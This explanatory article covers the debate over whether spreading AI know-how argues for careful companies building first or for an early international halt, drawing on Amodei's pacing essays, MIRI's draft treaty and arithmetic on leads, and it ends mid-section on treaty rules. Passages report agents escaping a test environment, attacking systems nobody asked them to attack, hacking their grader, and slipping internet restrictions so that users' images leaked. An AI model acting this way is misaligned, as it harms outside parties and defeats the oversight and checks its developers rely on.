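# Proliferation of AI know-how and the argument that the window for safe development is closing

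## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The proliferation of AI know-how means that the knowledge needed to build advanced artificial intelligence is spreading from a handful of laboratories to many companies and states. People draw two opposite conclusions from this spread. Some hold that nobody can stop the technology any more, so careful developers must build it before careless ones do. The closing window they warn of is the time left to build it first. Others hold that governments must stop it soon, because only a few organisations can build it today and many more will be able to later. For them, the window is the time left to stop it.

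The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and above all about the superintelligence that may follow them. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. Both sides worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its makers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. The problem is unsolved for superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post that there is not yet a plan to solve it (quoted in Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

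### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of the work. Developers first collect a huge number of examples, mostly text and images, from across the internet. They then remove duplicates and harmful material and put the rest into a standard format.

The next stage is pretraining. The developers feed the examples to a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. At the end of training, the weights hold everything the model has learned. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

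In post-training, the developers refine the base model by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, a method called reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answers, so no person has to judge them. Post-training takes less computing power than pretraining but more labour. Finally, the developers turn the model into a product by connecting it to tools such as a web browser.

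Compute means computing power, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to an estimate in the *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for a halt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars by early 2026. It also found that recent gains had come less from larger models than from post-training and from extra compute during use, when a model works through a problem in steps before it answers.

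Some of these inputs are knowledge and others are physical goods. The knowledge includes the network's design, the training algorithms, the rules for filtering data and the techniques for keeping a huge cluster of chips running. Engineers can read part of this in papers and published code. Another part is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn mainly through experience and from each other. Know-how covers both. Chips are physical goods, so a factory has to make each one and customs officers can stop shipments at a border. Data falls somewhere in between because it is easy to copy, but a good collection takes a lot of work to assemble.

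A model's weights are a file, so anyone who holds a copy has the finished model without needing the know-how or training chips that went into it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Where the weights stay secret, a rival can still try distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have given models strong abilities this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation helps others follow the leading developers, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher.

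A team can therefore know how to build a frontier model but lack the chips to do it. It can also run a very capable model that it would not know how to make.

### The argument for building

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the best-known statement of most of these steps, though not in this form. Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The recipe is widely known. The formula for powerful AI is "incredibly simple", writes Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and almost emerges by itself from the right mix of data and computation.
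2. The resources can be obtained, and they get cheaper. A dollar buys more computation each year, and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain from better methods alone at about threefold a year.
3. Many actors want the result. Amodei speaks of trillions of dollars a year, and of military value besides.
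4. So development goes on whoever abstains. If one company stops, others get there nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stops, authoritarian states carry on.
5. How safe the outcome is depends on who builds it and how. Safeguards, testing and the willingness to hold a model back are choices, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI risk as a throw of dice with fixed odds.
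6. So careful developers should build now.

The word "whoever" in the fourth step covers joint withdrawals as well as withdrawal by one company. It is easy to believe that one company's withdrawal would change little, but the claim that a joint withdrawal would also change little is much stronger and needs separate evidence about rival states. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, criticized the move from the weaker claim to the stronger one in TIME in March 2023. He wrote that many researchers expect a catastrophe, but each believes that others would go on if they quit, so they all think they "might as well keep going". Yudkowsky considers this a collective action problem that outsiders can solve by binding everyone at once. Amodei replies that no meaningful means of enforcement exists and that nobody could persuade authoritarian governments to stop.

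Other critics deny the fourth step outright. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because technologies follow money and regulation changes where the money is. This is a fair point about commercial developers, but it is weaker for a government that wants AI for its army.

The conclusion also needs two assumptions missing from the premises. The first is that it is possible to build very powerful AI safely. Amodei believes it is, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The second is that a careful company reduces the danger by more than it adds by speeding up the field. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates everyone, but thinks Anthropic still reduces the danger overall.

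"Build now" can also mean several things. The crudest version is to sprint, so that safe AI exists before unsafe AI does. Amodei rejects that version and says the aim is to set an example that competitors then have to match. In the essay, he calls stopping undesirable as well as infeasible, so proof that a halt could work would remove only one of his objections.

### The mirror argument

People who want a halt, an open-ended stop to making frontier AI more capable, start from the same two facts about the recipe and the resources. Their argument then turns:

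1. The recipe is spreading.
2. The resources get cheaper, so over time the bar for training a dangerous model drops.
3. Only a few actors can build frontier models today. The United States and China lead by a wide margin, MIRI observes, and most AI chips come from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC, which uses machines that only ASML makes.
4. If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe, however careful the builder.
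5. So a halt must come soon, while a few governments can still enforce it.

Both arguments rely on the scarcity of chips, but they disagree about how to use it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposes denying chips to autocracies to give democracies a few years to build more carefully. The underlying disagreement is about how much care can achieve. Putting a careful builder in front makes sense to someone who thinks that builder has good odds, but not to someone who thinks present methods will fail whoever uses them.

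The mirror argument also has a difficulty, because a halt that holds this year may fail in ten years if know-how keeps spreading and requirements keep falling. Its supporters accept this. Yudkowsky wanted a ceiling on training compute that falls as algorithms improve, and MIRI would restrict large training runs and some research on algorithms and chips. Such a halt has to slow the spread of know-how, which is much harder than counting chips.

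### Four windows

The window for enforcing a halt stays open as long as training a frontier model takes so many chips that inspectors can find them. It closes gradually, at an unknown rate. Estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, a run that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. A thousandfold drop then takes a little over six years at the low estimate and about twenty months at the high one. If the requirement fell so far that a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through compute would no longer work. AI may also take over the work of improving algorithms early, which would speed up the fall.

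Advocates of building use "window" differently, to mean the period in which careful developers hold a lead. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, says that "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," because a developer with a lead of months can stop to fix a problem. Amodei expects chip controls to preserve such a lead for a few years at most, after which the autocracies will make their own chips. However, a leader that slows down does not necessarily lose its lead at the same rate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

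The window for political agreement is less predictable because it can open as well as close. Objectors often tell MIRI that states lack the will for a treaty. MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until they suddenly gain it, and that a near miss or a rise in public support could bring about that change. Agreement could therefore become possible only after enforcement has become hard.

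Last, the window can mean the chance to build superintelligence at all. It could close for every country that doesn't get there first. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, warns that if the United States and China built superintelligence first, they would keep all other countries from following, by force if necessary, and could permanently limit those countries' technological progress. A permanent ban would close the window for everyone, but most advocates of a halt propose conditions for lifting it.

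### What each dispute tests

| Dispute | Premise at stake |
| --- | --- |
| How much of the know-how is public | That the recipe is widely known. If the essential part is tacit, both arguments lose some of their urgency. |
| How long a shortage of compute can hold back those who know how | That the resources can be obtained and get cheaper, and, for the mirror argument, how long "only a few actors" stays true. |
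| Whether societies have held back technologies they knew how to build | That development goes on whoever abstains. |
| Whether the United States and China would both hold back | The same premise in its strong form, where the main rivals abstain together. |
| Whether careful companies at the frontier make AI safer | That the outcome depends on who builds it and how. |
| Whether stronger defences could make the spread tolerable | That the choice lies between building first and halting. |
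| Whether people who want a halt should work with the builders | None directly. It is a quarrel about means among people who accept the mirror argument. |

### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

The public dispute took shape with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check. Other AI research could continue. The letter listed human cloning and human germline modification as precedents for restraint.

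The Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, dates the letter 22 March 2023, but it came out about a week later. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The Decoder also named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell among the signatories. The list eventually passed 31,000 names.

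Both arguments appeared in the exchange that followed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that, and that the request concerned only a "very small pool of actors". This defence works for a short pause but gets weaker with every month added. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little, and called for an indefinite, worldwide stop. The companies kept training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) judged that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones.

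Later proposals asked for more than six months. In a statement dated September 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Two months later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to that end in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Others preferred pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. A report covered in Axios' *First look* (July 2026) recommended a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, to spread progress that might otherwise take a year over perhaps a decade. Then more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need.

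In September 2026 the subject reached the general public, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies' systems and a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that spread around the world. Within days, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. President Trump resisted the calls, and China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but they were competing with one another, two of them were preparing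 to sell shares to the public, and the White House did not want to lose its lead over China.

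## The case for careful companies staying at the frontier and slowing it together

In January 2026, Amodei saw room for only "a slight moderation" in the pace of AI development. By the end of November he was asking for legal speed limits and had held back his own company's next model. He still believed that nobody could stop the technology, but he had changed his mind about how far the leading companies should slow down together.

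### Why stopping looked untenable in January

*The Adolescence of Technology* is mostly about five kinds of danger, but a few paragraphs near the end argue against stopping AI development. Amodei writes there that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. If data and raw computation are enough to create it, anyone who has both can do so, whereas a technology that depended on one laboratory's secret could disappear with that laboratory. He also describes a trap in which AI promises so much money that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip export controls and modest regulation, both of which he considered common sense.

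His solution was to combine export controls on chips and chipmaking machines with laws and industry standards to govern the race between companies in democracies. Those companies could then use the few years gained to build carefully and still finish comfortably ahead.

The plan helps only if careful work improves the odds. Amodei disputes the view that it cannot, which holds that a model trained on many different tasks learns that power is useful for nearly all of them and so comes to seek it. He objects that this assumes a model with one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing. He does accept that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, that some will be persistent and destructive, and that in a very capable model these could threaten humanity. Developers can look for such faults and correct them,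 and he calls the odds good if people act decisively. But he concedes that a fault may arise in training and stay hidden during tests, so the behaviour of today's models offers only limited reassurance.

### The Race to the Top

One company's caution does little to make other companies careful. Amodei's answer is a strategy he calls the Race to the Top, in which a company builds carefully, succeeds anyway, and so makes its competitors copy it. He describes several ways this can happen. Other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic has published them. Responsible practices attract good staff, and companies without those practices lose out on these people. Detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders judge the whole industry.

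His example comes from recruiting. When candidates join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. His account is plausible, but he gives no other evidence for it and doesn't name the practices or the companies.

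The strategy works best for a company in the lead, but Amodei concedes that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the safety gains do not justify the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate. He adds that a company could push its rivals towards better practices from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote that this works to some extent, though less powerfully.

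### From slight moderation to speed limits

Until early 2026, Anthropic had mainly backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block any model that failed. Amodei thought stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

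The same month, Anthropic asked developers to prepare a way to slow AI development before they needed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes the proposal as a mechanism for slowing or temporarily stopping development if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage.

By September, Amodei had decided it was time to slow down. One of the two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

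The other reason was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach* (Mills, 2026) reported that an OpenAI research model broke out of its test environment in July and launched cyberattacks. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

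The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a forecast, but the incident is good evidence that present training can produce agents that behave as these did. He says milder cases have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

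He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its models and training processes, roughly like that of an employee. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent. Without such people, nobody could verify a promise to slow down.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
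3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Developers would spend the extra time on alignment. Current models are capable enough to deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study those failures directly. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

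In Part 2, published in November, Amodei turned this plan into an outline for legislation, with required risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. He still called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because the benefits are great.

The speed limit is the most specific part. Amodei suggests that companies be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule is meant to draw a line between using AI for small jobs in AI research, such as writing code to filter data, and letting a model build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Companies have long used AI for the small jobs,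 and Amodei does not want to ban that.

The wait applies to each new generation, so it matters more as generations come faster. A 75-day wait would lengthen a six-month cycle by at most about 40 per cent, but it could more than triple the length of a one-month cycle. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, since researchers would keep working with the older model.

Amodei sees two ways to pace the frontier as a whole. A government could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block training and deployment at certain capability thresholds until safeguards catch up. He is open to both but prefers the thresholds, because they reward companies for making their technology safer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) prefers the caps. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that the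 science of risk assessment is good enough to avoid contested judgements about when a model is safe. That is a serious problem for thresholds, because a company under commercial pressure will dispute those judgements.

### Commitments and experiments

Anthropic announced several voluntary steps alongside the November proposals. They differ a good deal in how firmly they bind the company.

| Step | Standing at the end of November 2026 |
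| --- | --- |
| Employee-like access for outside evaluators | A unilateral commitment from September, now under way |
| Later start for the next pretraining run | A decision in force: at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if progress on safety disappoints |
| Moving staff from model-building to safety and security | Dozens moved indefinitely, more than 100 others on their way |
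| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | An experiment |
| 60- to 90-day wait | A proposal for legislation, which Anthropic does not yet apply to itself |
| Stopping altogether | A statement of what Anthropic would do if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely |

The evaluators include the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The staff figures come from *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), which also reports that the transfers include several senior leaders.

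Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay to a model's public release, but the passage from the essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* concerns pretraining. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company had separately held back the general release of new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

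Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gives up by delaying pretraining. One reader of StanislavKrym's forum post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because someone inside would expose it. The embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they can publish what they find.

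Lifland expects the six-week delay to push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60- to 90-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. All these figures are medians from wide distributions and depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. The ranking of the measures is easier to trust than the numbers, because a rule that applies to every new generation slows research repeatedly, while a single late start slows it only once.

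### How rivals and governments responded

If the Race to the Top works, rivals should copy Anthropic, and OpenAI quickly promised to do so on evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman would match Anthropic's commitment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he accepted that a shift towards safety would have a downside, but thought the shift was worth making to keep up confidence in American AI companies.

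On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting, and that the White House was considering whether to make the terms legally binding. Amodei counts the Accord as support for steps like his own.

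It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic's example caused. OpenAI had just had an alarming incident of its own, and the whole industry was under public pressure. Evaluators also cost companies fairly little, whereas a slowdown requires them to give up what they compete for. Imitation alone is therefore less likely to bring about a slowdown, and Amodei turned to legislation for that part.

OpenAI answered Part 2 within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. This goes further than a waiting period in one respect, because a ceiling, if anyone enforced it, could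 stop AI at a certain level rather than only slow its improvement. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

But the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common metric. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores and that the metric misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

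OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. Unlike Anthropic's delay, this pause followed security failures. In one, an agent found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and reached public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images.

Joint action may also break antitrust law, which can bar competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei has asked for a waiver. Even with one, agreement would be difficult. In October, Altman presented to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to accept one.

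Other critics think Amodei's rules would slow the United States too much. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, objected in August that mandatory testing would create long queues and handicap the country against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Fortune (2026) carried a reply that regulated industries can stay competitive. Stuart Russell often jokes that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. This comparison addresses competition at home but not with China. Amodei argues that the American lead over China leaves room for reasonable precautions and that Congress can protect that lead with tighter chip controls.

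### What a lead buys

Whether a leader has room to slow down depends partly on the size of its lead. Suppose it is 8 months ahead of a follower and both normally improve at the same speed. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 8 months. If the leader halves its speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, so the follower needs 16 months. The leader makes 8 months' worth of normal progress in that time, so it gains 8 extra months for safety work, the same as if it had stopped.

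A leader that slows down gains extra time equal to its lead before the follower catches up, whatever speed it slows to. Call the lead *L* months and the leader's new speed *s*, as a fraction of normal. The follower catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. In that time the leader makes progress that would normally take *sL*/(1 − *s*) months, and the difference between the two is always *L*.

How a leading company slows down affects which models researchers can study. A company with an 8-month lead that stops today gives them 8 extra months with today's models, while one that halves its speed spreads those months over increasingly strong models. If researchers learn more about the dangers from stronger models, as Amodei argues, it makes sense to save much of the lead for later. The risk in waiting is that the lead shrinks or the dangerous model arrives sooner than expected.

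How long a company can slow down without being overtaken depends on who else slows down. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that slows alone can use only its small lead over its American rivals, and six weeks is a large part of that. If all the American companies slow together, they can use their lead over China, which is why coordination matters so much to Amodei.

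Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment and also wants to keep the American lead. A lead of 6 to 12 months is too short for both if China continues at full speed, so either chip controls must lengthen the lead or China must slow down too. Lifland goes further. He thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and so would probably require an international agreement, which Amodei mentions only sparingly in Part 2.

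So far the follower has moved at a fixed speed. In practice followers distil the leader's models, read its papers and hire its staff, so some of their speed comes from the leader. Let *d* be the share of the follower's speed that depends on the leader's. If the leader stops, the follower continues at 1 − *d* of its former speed. The time gained rises from *L* to *L*/(1 − *d*), again whatever speed the leader chooses. For a lead of 8 months:

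| Share of the follower's speed that depends on the leader | Follower catches up if the leader stops | Follower catches up if the leader halves its speed | Time gained for safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| A quarter | about 11 months | about 21 months | about 11 months |
| Half | 16 months | 32 months | 16 months |
| All | never | never | no limit |

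If Chinese companies got half their speed from American ones, a lead of 6 to 12 months would give the Americans one to two years before they were caught, which is about what Amodei wants. Nobody knows the true share, and this simple model probably overstates how much time the leader has. A follower can keep distilling last year's models and reading last year's papers, so it may slow down only once it has caught up and has to find the next improvement itself. In that case, it would still catch up after 8 months but would then take longer to go further.

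The arithmetic also holds only if a company slows everything that produces progress. A company that postpones one pretraining run while its researchers keep working delays its overall progress by much less time than it delays the run.

### From "others will build it" to "we should build it"

A careful company should build powerful AI only if taking part makes the outcome better, even if rivals would build it anyway. Amodei's concession about speeding up the field counts against the claim that taking part helps. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, and that some of them argued it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

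Amodei could answer that the effect on speed is small. If others would arrive nearly as fast without Anthropic, then Anthropic cannot have accelerated them by much. But he would then need to explain why a company that makes so little difference to the pace should make a large difference to safety. The best explanation is that progress depends on the whole field's resources, while a safety practice needs only one company to show that it works. This has some merit, but rivals copy methods for making models more capable just as readily, and a leader's success shows them which methods are worth trying. The two effects therefore differ only in degree, and Amodei offers his company's record as evidence without measuring either.

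A second difficulty is that every company can make the same argument. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, uses illustrative odds to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He argues that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does.

The bet is fragile. Suppose three companies are equally likely to get there first, and one of them puts the odds of a good outcome at 80 per cent if it wins and 60 per cent if another does. By that estimate, the odds are 60 per cent if it withdraws and about 67 per cent if it stays (one third of 80 plus two thirds of 60). But its presence may also lower everyone's odds, for example by leaving less time for safety work, and staying helps only if that loss is less than 7 points. If all three companies believe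 they are more careful than the other two, at least two of them are wrong, and those two add to the haste without bringing the 7-point gain.

Amodei's reply is to change the race for everyone. Dearnaley describes Anthropic as asking all the frontier laboratories, itself included, to slow down, while refusing to stop alone. This is the strongest form of the case, because all three companies in the example could do better by slowing together than by racing. The argument for staying therefore depends on a real effort to bind every company to slow down, since a company that used it only to justify building would have no answer to a rival that did the same.

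In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies for the race they now cite. He argues that they stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This criticism fits the industry as a whole better than it fits Anthropic, which helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Still, Anthropic did not ask for binding limits until 2026. Amodei defends the timing by arguing that the dangers were too ill-defined before then, and that a law written too early might have missed them.

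The conclusion that careful companies should stay at the frontier is also very profitable for those already there. Quartz read the January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion, the largest on record. When the company announced the training delay eleven days after its stock market debut, its shares rose by about 7 per cent. The rise is weak evidence about motives, since rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking were circulating that weekend, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much harm.

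An interest in a conclusion does not make it false, and Amodei answers that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that their delays put them at a competitive disadvantage. But earlier in 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety pledge and said that it would race rivals rather than delay risky AI. It could also relax the 14-day experiment if competition gets harder. That is a reason to put more weight on the laws Amodei is asking for, which Anthropic could not revise by itself.

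## The case for an international halt while it can still be enforced

The laws Amodei wants would still let companies build superintelligence, only later and after more tests. People who want a halt think no test or safeguard available today would be good enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, start their draft treaty from the same claim.

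They point out that nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal, or say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. Companies have also failed at easier problems. Users can still find inputs that get around a model's restrictions, and models lie and exploit loopholes despite their developers' efforts. The harder problems will probably appear only in models so capable that nobody could recover from a failure. If so, a careful builder faces the same unsolved problem as a careless one, and it matters little who builds such a model first. Amodei, by contrast, thinks researchers can now study and correct the failures seen in current models. Those failures show that the problem is unsolved, but not how long it would take to solve.

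A halt could be justified even if catastrophe is much less likely than the book claims. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a good reason to take drastic measures seriously, but a halt has its own risks, so its supporters also have to show that it would lower the overall risk.

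A halt also has to cover every country. The same authors estimate that the United States could stop alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Proponents of a halt want to act early because know-how and hardware are spreading. Chips are harder to find when there are more of them in more places, and governments that come to see AI as a strategic asset may build secret facilities. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Waiting for clear evidence of danger risks reaching that point, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model.

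Campaign groups take this case to the public and to politicians. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and volunteers, while ControlAI, based in London, lobbies legislators. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, has spent years arguing with colleagues who dismissed the idea. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she wrote that the initial answer to whether to try slowing AI down should be a strong "probably", but that people in AI safety usually said "of course not" and changed the subject.

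One reason people have dismissed a halt is the belief that rivals are bound to race. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself in the essay, challenges that belief in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He imagines two countries, one of which puts the risk of extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the rival rushes, this country should rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, and a more favourable world order may not be worth that.

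Suppose the country values a surviving world that it leads at 1 and a surviving world that it shares at *m*. Rushing against a patient rival is then worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9*m*, so it should hold back if *m* is above about 0.56. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does. A country would still rush if it thought a shared world was only half as good as one it leads, or if it did not believe in the risk.

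### How MIRI's agreement would work

The draft treaty of November 2025 would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council that decides unanimously. Other powerful states might join it later. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, inspecting facilities and updating the rules. Its director-general could change a threshold in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need the Council's approval.

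The rules for training depend on the amount of compute:

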